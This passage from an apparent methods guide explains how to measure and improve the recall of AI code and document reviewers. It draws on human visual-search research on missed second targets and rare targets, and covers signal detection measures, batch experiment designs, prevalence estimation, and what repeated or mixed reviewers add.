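| 80% | 80% | 88% | Flaw A makes the reviewer more likely to report B |

The last result is possible because finding one flaw could prompt a model to look harder or to trust the document less.

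The team should also count the findings that match no known flaw, to estimate false alarms. When radiologists miss a second abnormality, they sometimes raise fewer false alarms too, but not always. If the reviewer's false alarms fall along with its recall, it may have raised its decision criterion, which is the amount of evidence it needs before reporting a flaw.

#### Why every document counts

Scoring B only in documents where the reviewer found A may make a reviewer seem to stop too early when it doesn't. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that a similar method, common in research on people, can produce an effect where none exists. Researchers measured how often people found a hard target, but counted only the trials in which they found the other target first. This left out the trials in which people found the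 hard target first, which tend to be the ones where it was easiest to see.

In the forest experiment, people found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 46.2% of the time when there was also an easy face and they hadn't found the hard one first. Leaving out the trials where they found the hard face first would have lowered the figure to 55.4% even if the easy face had no effect, so this bias accounts for about 3 points of the 12-point drop.

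With models, the bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose a reviewer is thorough in half of its runs, catching any flaw 90% of the time, and careless in the other half, catching any flaw 50% of the time. Its recall for B is 70% whether or not A is present. But runs in which it finds A are more likely to be thorough, so its recall for B in those runs is 76%. That increase would hide a real fall of six points. Counting every document avoids the problem because the team, not the reviewer, decides which documents contain A.

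#### How many documents the experiment needs

The team needs about 290 documents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090. With 50 documents per version, the team could reliably detect only a fall to about 55% or lower.

These numbers assume that each version uses different documents. Testing all versions of the same documents usually takes fewer documents. Suppose that when A replaces the harmless edit, the reviewer stops finding B in 15% of documents and starts finding it in 5%. About 155 documents, each tested in all three versions, would then be enough.

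If recall of B falls, the team can vary A. Making A the same kind of flaw as B in half of the documents would test whether the model, like people, is less likely to miss a second flaw that resembles the first. Planting several copies of A would show whether the effect grows with the number of flaws found.

### Telling early stopping from inability

A fall in recall shows that A interferes with B, but it doesn't show that the reviewer stopped early. To find out whether it did, the team can check whether the reviewer reports B under slightly different conditions.

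| What recovers B | Likely cause of the miss | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the working log | The reviewer noticed B but left it out of the report | Check the log against the report |
| Removing a limit on findings or a confidence threshold | The instructions kept B out | Collect everything, then sort it |
| Asking "What else is wrong?" in the same session | The reviewer ended its list early | Ask the question every time |
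| Starting a new session with the same document | Chance differences between runs | Review more than once |
| Fixing A and starting a new session | A interfered with B | Review again after each round of fixes |
| Asking only about B's category | The general request was too broad | Run a separate pass for each category |
| None of these | The reviewer probably can't recognize B | Try another model, more context or a person |

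A single recovered flaw proves little, because any second attempt may succeed by luck. The team should ask each follow-up question for all versions and compare the totals. For example, suppose the reviewer finds B in 232 of 290 documents with the harmless edit and in 203 of 290 with A. After "What else is wrong?", it finds B in 12 more documents with the harmless edit and 41 more with A. Both totals are now 244, or 84%, which is good evidence that A made the reviewer end its list early. If the total with A had risen only to 217, most of the gap would remain, and A would probably be interfering in some other way.

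In 12 documents from the version with the harmless edit, the reviewer missed B at first but found it when asked again. A wasn't in those documents, so the reviewer may have stopped early without a first find to trigger it.

Asking what else is wrong implies that there are more flaws, and a model may invent some, as GPT-4o did when the prompt overstated the number of flaws. The team should ask the same question about documents without B and count the new false alarms. A neutral wording is safer, such as "Check the document again and report any further flaws, or say that there are none."

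New sessions help separate chance misses from consistent ones. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes a similar test in which 22 people searched each display twice. When a display had two easily visible targets, people missed a target both times on 4.8% of displays, about the rate expected by chance. When one target was faint, the figure was 17.8%, so some of the misses were systematic.

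The same reasoning applies to a model. If every run had an independent 70% chance of finding B, all five runs would miss it in about 0.2% of documents. If all five miss it in 10% of documents, the reviewer has a consistent problem with those documents, and rerunning it the same way is unlikely to help. Snyk saw this in its largest application, where Opus 4.6 got the same score in all five runs.

The team can also test whether A interferes with finding B by comparing new sessions after A is fixed with new sessions in which A remains. If the reviewer finds B more often once A is gone, A was interfering. Similarly, people searching an image do better when experimenters show it again without the target they had already found. In code review, repeating the review after the fix takes little extra work, because the author has to fix A anyway and many tools review the new version automatically.

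A separate pass for each category can show that the model can recognize a problem that a general review missed, but naming the category also gives it a hint. The team should run every category on every document, including documents without that kind of problem, so that the model can't infer from the request that the problem is present. It should also compare the results with those from the same number of general passes. Otherwise, it could mistake the benefit of several attempts for the benefit of narrower instructions.

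Agents leave more direct evidence, because their records show which files they opened and when. The team can count the steps an agent takes after finding A, excluding those spent investigating or describing A. This avoids the problem with total time in the early studies of radiologists. If the agent opens fewer other files when A is present and never reaches the one that contains B, it stopped searching too early. If it opens that file and still says nothing about B, it either failed to recognize B or chose not to report it.

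Most teams can start with the quickest checks. Reading the prompt for limits and thresholds takes a few minutes, and comparing 50 logs with their final reports takes perhaps a day. Asking the follow-up questions requires only documents with known flaws, which the team will have if it has already measured recall. The full experiment is worth the extra work when those checks recover many flaws and the team needs to know whether reviews that report flaws need a second look more than clean reviews do.

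## Testing whether rare flaws are missed more often

People miss a larger share of the things they search for, such as cancers or weapons in suitcases, when those things are rare. An AI reviewer could have the same problem when it works for a team that makes few mistakes. But rarity also changes what a clean review is worth even if the reviewer catches the same share of flaws as before, so a team has to separate that effect from any change in the reviewer's behavior.

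### What rarity does when the reviewer stays the same

The reviewer in the earlier example flags a third of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results of the residual-risk formula for this reviewer at four prevalences of flawed changes.

| Prevalence | Residual risk after a clean review | Share of flagged changes that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 23% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 73% |
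| 2% | 1.5% | 94% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 97% |

When 1% of changes are flawed, over 99% of clean reviews are right, but this is almost entirely because programmers write so few flawed changes. A clean review lowers the chance that a change is flawed from 1% to 0.7%.

The last column can mislead a team in the opposite direction. If its code improves until only 1% of changes are flawed, about 99 of every 102 flagged changes will be sound. Programmers may conclude that the tool has got worse, even though its recall and false alarm rate have not changed.

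More accurate reviewers have this problem too. Farrag uses the corrected error rates of models asked to explain and fix bugs to calculate what share of their rejections would be of correct code. The share would be 12.1% if 30% of programs were buggy, and 34.7% if 10% were. At the same error rates, it would be about 85% if 1% of programs were buggy.

A prevalence effect is something else: a change in the miss rate itself when flaws become rarer or more common.

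### The prevalence effect in people

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, and false alarms fell.

Experts show the same pattern. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work over many months. In North American screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers when half the cases had cancer and 30% of the same cancers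 in the clinic.

Extremely rare targets may be missed even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common targets were different items, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each one was to see.

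### Sensitivity and decision criterion

When targets are rare, a searcher may miss a larger share of them because it has become worse at telling them from everything else, or because it needs more evidence to report one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, has a separate measure for each cause.

We can model a review as giving every item a suspicion score and reporting the items that score above a cutoff. The scores of sound items form one bell curve, and the scores of flawed items form another with the same spread and a higher average. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In medicine, "sensitivity" instead means recall. The decision criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the cutoff. A positive c means the reviewer needs stronger evidence to report a flaw.

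d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z, which is NORM.S.INV in most spreadsheets, turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, z gives 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. The table compares this case with two ways recall could fall to 60%.

| Case | Recall | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
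|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws are common | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Flaws are rare and the criterion rises | 60% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| Flaws are rare and sensitivity falls | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

When only the criterion has risen, the reviewer can regain its old recall by reporting weaker suspicions, at the price of its old false alarm rate. When sensitivity has fallen, no cutoff can restore both rates. (In that case c changes even though the cutoff stays where it was, because the midpoint has moved.)

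People's criterion rises when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average shift in criterion, 1.80 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

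People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that both people's criterion and the time they took before answering "absent" changed with prevalence. They proposed two separate thresholds, one for judging each object and another for ending the search. Habit can also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some tasks people get used to answering "absent" and do it too quickly.

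A higher criterion can be a sensible response when flaws are rare. Out of 1,000 items with 20 flaws, the reviewer in the first row of the table would miss 4 flaws and raise 196 false alarms. With the higher criterion in the second row, it would miss 8 and raise about 75, cutting total errors by more than half but raising the residual risk after a clean review from 0.5% to 0.9%. The higher criterion is better unless a missed flaw does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is often the case in security or contract work.

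### Feedback and remedies

The human effect seems to depend on learning that targets are rare. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were told after every answer whether it was right. They missed more targets and spent less time searching when 20% of the displays had a target than when 80% did. Another 98 people did the same task without feedback. Their miss rate did not change reliably, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare, perhaps because they suspected that they were missing some. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in criterion in studies that gave feedback after every answer.

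Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. Only one raised detection of rare targets. It used short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

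Planting known targets among the real work has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that it helped, apparently because it made people expect those targets more often. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

Misleading people about their errors can also work. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual effect, making people too ready to report cancer.

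### How a model could come to expect few flaws

A model that reviews each change in a new session doesn't remember earlier changes, so it can't learn from them that flaws are rare, and the human effect can't arise in the same way. A shared session, the prompt or training could still lead a model to expect flaws to be rare.

Items share a session when an agent works through many files in one conversation, or when a tool puts several changes in one prompt. The clauses of a long contract also share a session. If 2 of 200 clauses are defective, the model reads 99 sound clauses for every defective one. A tool that saves programmers' dismissals of its comments and later shows them to the model would also give it feedback.

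Some earlier results are compatible with a prevalence effect inside long documents but don't establish one. Lovering and colleagues planted one inconsistency in each document, so planted errors were sparser in longer documents. Recall was lower in those documents, but length alone could explain that. In the vulnerability tests by Pushkar and colleagues, recall mostly fell as flaws became more common, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

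A prompt can state or imply a flaw rate. For example, "Find the bug" implies that there is a bug, while "This change has passed all tests and two human reviews" implies that there probably isn't. Models can take such hints too literally, as several did when a prompt overstated the number of grammar errors in a passage.

Training could also leave a model with a default expectation of how common flaws are. That default would not change with a team's own flaw rate, so recall measured on a balanced test set would already include its effect.

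Models may also miss a kind of flaw because it was rare in their training text. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested eight small models on medical diagnosis. The models were right in 7% to 41% of cases of less rare diseases, but in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases of ultra-rare ones. The accuracy of a program that retrieves diseases by their symptoms fell only from 31% to 26%. Diseases that few people have also tend to appear less often in training text, and the study could not fully separate the effects of these two kinds of rarity. The result is a reason to expect low recall on an obscure kind of bug, but that recall should be equally low whether the bug appears in 2% or 50% of the files under review.

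As of December 2026, no published study appears to have varied the share of flawed items and measured the effect on an AI reviewer's recall. Until one does, it is reasonable to assume that recall measured on a balanced test set carries over to work with few flaws, provided that each item is reviewed in its own session and the prompt doesn't suggest how common flaws are. The flaws in the work must also be as hard to find as those in the test set, which they won't be if earlier checks have removed the easy ones.

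### What happens when the prompt states a rate

The closest evidence comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which studied how models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The study used six open-weight base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the versions their developers had trained further as assistants. The base models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Some prompts included a sentence giving the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

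Laubrock compared prompts that stated a 20% share of AI texts with prompts that stated an 80% share, in 72 combinations of model version, type of text and order of the answer options. In 48 of them, the criterion moved towards answering "AI" when the stated share was higher. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion had no room to move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

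Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changes the odds that a text is by an AI from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal judge would raise its odds by the same factor, a shift of 2.77 on the natural log scale that Laubrock used. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After assistant training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, so they relied too much on the stated rate. Gemma 3 4B's shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

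The study tested models on judging authorship, which is a different task from reviewing. Many did no better than chance, and some did worse. They are also much smaller than the models in current review products, and they answered without reasoning first. Still, the study shows that one sentence about how common something is can change how readily a model reports it.

Even a model that used the stated rate perfectly could become a bad reviewer. Take a judge with a d′ of 1.68 that minimizes total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally. When half of the items are flawed, it catches 80% of the flaws. If it is told that only 2% are flawed, it minimizes errors by flagging so few items that it catches about 7% of the flaws and raises almost no false alarms. It would then make about 19 errors per 1,000 items, nearly all of them misses, compared with 20 if it passed everything unread. A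 team should therefore keep its flaw rate out of the review prompt unless a test shows that including it does no harm. If the team wants fewer false alarms, it can specify how much evidence a finding needs and measure the effect on recall.

### The batch experiment

To test for a prevalence effect, a team can have the reviewer judge the same flawed items in batches where 50%, 10% or 2% of the items are flawed. The items should be short, such as single functions or contract clauses, so that 50 fit easily into one session. The numbers below assume 100 flawed items and batches of 50.

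| Prevalence | Flawed items per batch | Batches | Verdicts on sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 900 |
| 2% | 1 | 100 | 4,900 |

About 500 different sound items are enough if each one appears in several batches. The team then reviews the items under four conditions.

1. **Separate sessions, no stated rate.** The model sees one item at a time, so the prevalence of the batch can't affect it. A single run is the baseline for all three prevalences, and a second run shows how much recall varies by chance.
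2. **Separate sessions, stated rate.** The team repeats the run three times with a sentence that puts the share of flawed items at 50%, 10% or 2%. Only that sentence differs between the runs.
3. **Shared session, no stated rate.** The model gets the 50 items of a batch one after another, with its earlier verdicts still in the conversation.
4. **Shared session, stated rate.** This is the same, with the true rate in the prompt.

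The last two conditions matter because experience and instructions may not have the same effect. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that their effects differ in people.

Every batch should have the same number of items in random order, because a difference in length or position could look like an effect of rarity. The team should compare each flawed item with itself across prevalences. If the reviewer stops finding 20 of the 100 flawed items at 2% prevalence and starts finding 5 that it missed at the higher prevalence, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point fall. The 2005 experiment found a larger effect, with misses rising from 7% to 30%. Verdicts from one session may rise and fall together, so four sessions at 50% prevalence are too few. The team should regroup the items and repeat those batches several times.

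For each condition, the team calculates recall, the false alarm rate, d′ and c. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total before dividing avoids this.

| Change from 50% to 2% prevalence | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false alarms fall, d′ is steady | The criterion rose | Remove the stated rate or use separate sessions |
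| Recall falls, false alarms don't | Sensitivity fell | Use separate sessions, and check whether examples of flaws help |
| Recall is steady, false alarms rise | The model counts more things as flaws, like people without feedback | Allow for more false alarms |
| Nothing changes | No sign of a prevalence effect | Use the same recall at every prevalence |

Sensitivity could fall at low prevalence for a reason unrelated to expectation. In a shared session at 50% prevalence, the other 24 flawed items may serve as examples of what flaws in this kind of work look like, while a session at 2% has no other flawed items. Adding a few worked examples to every prompt would remove most of that difference.

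If the reviewer is an agent, the team should also count the files it opens and the tools it uses on each sound item. If those counts fall over a session when flaws are rare but not when they are common, the agent is ending its searches sooner, as people do.

The team can then repeat the shared sessions with feedback after each verdict, since feedback strengthens the effect in people. This imitates a programmer dismissing one comment after another.

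The full experiment takes over 6,000 verdicts for each shared condition, but many teams won't need it. If the production tool starts a new session for every item and carries nothing over, the first two conditions are enough. If the prompt also contains no statement of how common flaws are, the only thing left to test is the effect of adding one.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The residual-risk formula needs the prevalence, which few teams know. The share of items that the reviewer flags is easy to count, but it mixes real flaws with false alarms. If q is that share, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

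q = pr + (1 − p)f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the example with 10% prevalence, the reviewer flags 123 of 1,000 changes, so q is 12.3%. With a recall of 33% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the correction gives 2.3 / 23, or 10%, the true prevalence.

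The estimate is only as good as the two rates behind it. If the false alarm rate is really 11%, the same 123 flags imply a prevalence of 5.9%. If it is 9%, they imply 13.8%. Lee and colleagues give an approximate standard error:

standard error = √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/s + p²r(1 − r)/k] / (r − f)

Here n is the number of items reviewed in production, s the number of sound items in the test set and k the number of flawed ones. With 1,000 changes reviewed and 200 test items of each kind, the standard error in the example is 9.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to 29%. A recall of 99.2% and a false alarm rate of 5.9%, as in Farrag's study, would narrow the interval to about 6% to 14%.

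When flaws are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten sound items and ten flawed ones, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In the example, splitting the same 400 labels into 340 sound and 60 flawed test items would reduce the standard error to 8.2 points.

The correction works only if recall is clearly higher than the false alarm rate. When the two are close, it divides by a number near zero. Rajan's security reviewer flagged vulnerable and fixed samples about equally often, so its flag rate can't be used to estimate prevalence.

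The correction also assumes that real flaws are as easy to catch as the planted ones in the test set. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed, and the reviewer flags 5% of sound changes. If it catches 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of real ones, it will flag 8.5% of all changes, and the corrected estimate of prevalence will be 4.7%, less than half the true figure.

A prevalence effect also makes the correction wrong. Suppose a reviewer has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% on a balanced test set. In production, where 2% of items are flawed, its criterion rises and the rates fall to 60% and 7.6%. It then flags about 8.7% of items, and correcting with the test-set rates gives a prevalence of minus 19%. Chance can produce an estimate slightly below zero, and Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at zero. An estimate this far below zero means that the test-set rates no longer apply,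 and the team should measure both rates again under production conditions before using them to calculate residual risk.

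## What a second, third or different reviewer adds

A team that knows its AI reviewer misses flaws can run the same model again, add a different model, change the instructions, or write ordinary code to find the flaws that code can detect. Each option can catch more flaws, but most also raise more false alarms.

Union recall is the share of flaws that at least one of several reviews reports. The union false alarm rate is the share of sound items that at least one of them flags. Adding reviews never lowers either rate, so union recall means little on its own. After twenty passes, a reviewer that flagged 10% of items at random each time would have flagged 88% of both the flawed and the sound items.

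### More readings, other models and new instructions

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared several of these options on the same programs. The study used CrossAudit, a tool in which a model from one vendor normally reviews work by a model from another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was shown only some of the tests and wrote two short Python functions for each of 540 problems. Dong kept the 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a random 150 of those that passed both. A program counted as flagged if the review reported at least one problem serious enough to block it.

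The table's last column gives the residual risk when every reading is clean and 10% of programs are flawed. The real share of flawed programs among those that passed the visible tests is close to 10%.

| Readings | Flawed programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
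| Twenty, pooled across three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Four by GPT-6 Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 6.4% |

Eight readings nearly tripled recall, to 30.0%, but a clean result from all eight lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.5%. Recall rose by about 1.7 points for each percentage point of extra false alarms, and this ratio barely changed between the second reading and the eighth. The recall estimate comes from 110 flawed programs across 56 problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 41%.

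Pooling readings from different models raised recall further but more than doubled the false alarms. Twenty clean readings from the pool are therefore worth hardly more than eight from GPT-5.6 Terra alone.

Differences between models are hard to separate from differences in how readily they call a problem serious. Eight readings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 flawed programs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But when Dong counted every finding, including minor ones, Sonnet flagged 59.1% of the flawed programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. A buyer who compares two reviewers at their default settings may be comparing their thresholds for flagging a program.

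The added instruction told the reviewer to find what the visible tests do not cover. It raised the number of flawed programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. Eight readings with the instruction had higher recall than the pool of twenty, at about the same false alarm rate. The instruction suited this test unusually well because every flawed program had passed the visible tests, so the gain will probably be smaller on flaws in general.

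More flags did not clearly lead to better programs. After one round of revision, the added instruction raised the share of programs passing the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 12.1. Some flags were also for the wrong reason. In one ordinary reading, GPT-5.6 Terra reported findings on nine flawed programs, but only five to seven of those findings described the actual failure.

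Describing the task more precisely can help without adding readings. In a second study, on scientific code, the prompt presented a whole research problem, although each program solved only one step. Over eight readings, the reviewer flagged 87.7% of flawed programs and 68.7% of correct ones, partly for not solving the whole problem. When Dong specified the step to review, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. A clean result was about equally good evidence that a program was correct under either prompt, but the new prompt cleared twice as many correct programs.

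### Random and systematic misses

Running a reviewer again can recover random misses, which vary from pass to pass, but not systematic ones, which recur every time.

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separated random from systematic misses in people. Participants searched for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice, at unpredictable points in the session. On displays of 18 letters, they missed 41% of the targets the first time and 36% the second. If all the misses were random, they would miss 15% of the targets both times (0.41 × 0.36). If all were systematic, they would miss 36% both times. They actually missed 20% both times, so a second look would have halved the misses. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the misses on these displays were random.

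The same arithmetic shows that AI reviewers' misses are often systematic. For *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 web applications and asked AI agents to find them by clicking and typing like a user. They ran two small models four times each. The table compares union recall in these runs and in Dong's study with the union recall expected if every flaw were equally easy to find and every miss were random. The expected value is 1 − (1 − r)^K, where r is the recall of each pass and K is the number of passes.

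| Reviewer | Passes | Recall, one pass | Union recall | Union recall if all misses were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, web applications | 4 | 21.1% | 35.8% | 61% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, web applications | 4 | 24.7% | 45.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Python functions | 8 | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |

About half of the two web agents' misses were systematic on the scale that Wolfe and colleagues used, compared with a fifth of the human searchers'. The gains from repeated runs also shrank quickly. DeepSeek's second run added 8.2 points of recall and its fourth added 2.1, while GLM's second run added 10.2 points and its fourth added 4.5.

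Reruns probably added many wrong reports, although Wang and colleagues give no combined false alarm rate for the four runs. In single runs, only 10% of DeepSeek's reports and 6% of GLM's matched a planted defect. Of the 20 unmatched reports checked for each model, only one of DeepSeek's and four of GLM's described real defects that were already in the applications.

The number of findings can stay steady even when the findings themselves change between passes. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns past security fixes into rules, lists the places in a codebase that match a rule, and asks a model to judge each one. They scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini, giving the model the same 8,115 places to judge each time.

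The ten scans reported similar totals, between 125 and 147 vulnerable locations each, but together they reported 243 distinct locations. Only 56 appeared in all ten scans, and 55 appeared in just one. On average, the second scan added 32 locations, the third added 18 and the tenth added 5.5.

Nobody confirmed that these locations were vulnerable, so the additional findings don't establish a gain in recall. When the same tool scanned 14 other projects, a later stage examined 2,125 findings and rejected 1,099 as not bugs or not exploitable. A team that reruns such a scan will probably spend much of its time ruling findings out.

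### When different models miss the same flaws

Adding a different model helps most when it finds what the current one misses systematically. Models often make the same mistakes, though.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. The correction used earlier for related flaws in the same document gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges as accurate as these models would almost never all be wrong together, so nine clean reviews could be much weaker evidence than they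 look.

Kohli studied majority votes on a language task, so the result doesn't mean that nine reviewers find only as many flaws as two. But a similar correlation between reviewers' misses would lower union recall, the share of flaws that at least one reviewer finds. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws. If their misses were independent, 16% of flaws would be missed by both. With a correlation of 0.39, that share would be 0.4² + 0.39 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 25%. The second reviewer would then add 15 percentage points of recall instead of 24.

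Improving the tool around a model can help find more defects than adding other models. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 running in a simple set-up found 40 of the 95 defects. Pooling its findings with those of five other models in that set-up raised the total to 53. In Claude Code, which has its own planning and memory, Opus 5.5 alone found 69 and filed 237 reports instead of 383. Eighteen of the defects were missed by all seven of these agents.

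Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. Its developers later disclosed 64 vulnerabilities in that version. Wu and colleagues' tool found 33 of these with GPT-5 mini. Running the same tool with a second model, Kimi K2.5, brought the total to 35. Adding the results of three other companies' tools, which searched the code in different ways, brought it to 43.

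*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) suggests a much larger benefit from mixing models. Of 154 confirmed issues in 18 reviews at one software team, 87 were each found by only one model. The average share of issues covered rose from 33.6% with one provider to 57.1% with two.

Both figures probably overstate how much models differ. The answer key consists almost entirely of the models' own findings, so it leaves out flaws they all missed. The 33.6% also counts a provider as missing every issue in code it never reviewed. On the code they did review, most models found between 47% and 64% of the issues. Stone doesn't report how many false alarms the additional models added.

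Using a different model as the reviewer can make the work worse if the reviewer edits it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another return a final version without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that were correct from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5 reviewing its own work raised it to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed three and broke thirteen, lowering the share from 91.4% to 82.8%. A team should test each pair of models in the roles it plans to give them. Until the results are good, the reviewer should suggest changes instead of making them.

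### Checks written in ordinary code

A short program can find some flaws without a model's judgement. It can check that every number in a report matches its source, that no row appears twice, or that every cross-reference points to something that exists. It gives the same answer every time, but it finds only the kinds of flaw its author wrote it to find.

Dong tested this combination on 74 short reports of scientific results, each with a sound version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the program's log disagreed. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. The code checks compared the numbers, and a model then read each report four times.

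| Report | Number | Flagged by code checks | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers disagree | 49 | 49 | Not tested separately |
| Same wrong number everywhere | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Intended to be sound | 74 | 0 | 12 |

The model's prompt included the results of the code checks, so its performance on the first row doesn't show what it would find without them. On the second row, it usually worked out the right answer from the program. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where every file gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations.

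Eight of the twelve flags on supposedly sound reports were correct. Most of these reports falsely stated that the program had taken its inputs from a particular file. Counting all twelve as false alarms would have tripled the model's apparent number of mistakes.

In another study, Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data and left 140 others unchanged. A program written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables, a model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The program flagged none of the unchanged tables and the model flagged four. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which are easy for code to find. But it flagged a column that mixed two units of length, because three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6.

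These files were small, and the model would probably do worse on large ones. Still, code checks cost little to run and raised no false alarms in either study, so it makes sense to run them and fix what they find before paying for a model's review.

### Why a flat curve doesn't mean the work is clean

Repeated passes can stop producing new findings while flaws remain, because the reviewer keeps giving the same answer. Before starting, Dong decided to call a recall curve flat if the last reading added less than one percentage point. Claude Haiku 4.5's eighth reading added 0.23 points, yet the model had flagged only about 17% of the flawed programs. Dong's tool ran it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Other reviewers flagged many of the programs that Haiku had passed.

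Reruns also can't find flaws that never reach the model. Wu and colleagues scanned a version of Pillow with 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Only five were among the 8,115 places the model judged. A typical scan reported one of the five, and ten scans together reported four. The tool's rules had not picked out fourteen of the other sixteen, and a filter had removed the remaining two. New rules could find some of those sixteen.

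A reviewer can find some flaws but is unlikely to catch them on any one pass. If it has a 2% chance of catching a flaw on each pass, it has an 85% chance of missing that flaw eight times in a row.

In other cases, the reviewer can't know what the right behavior is. In Dong's study, twenty pooled readings left 57 of the 110 flawed programs unflagged. Two models rated these programs and agreed that for 44 of them, the specification didn't settle the answer that the hidden tests expected. A specification might define how to sort a list, for example, but not how to handle ties. The ratings are weak evidence about the cause, because Dong added them after seeing the results and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study. Some of these flaws were also detectable, since only 32 programs remained unflagged after forty readings under six set-ups.

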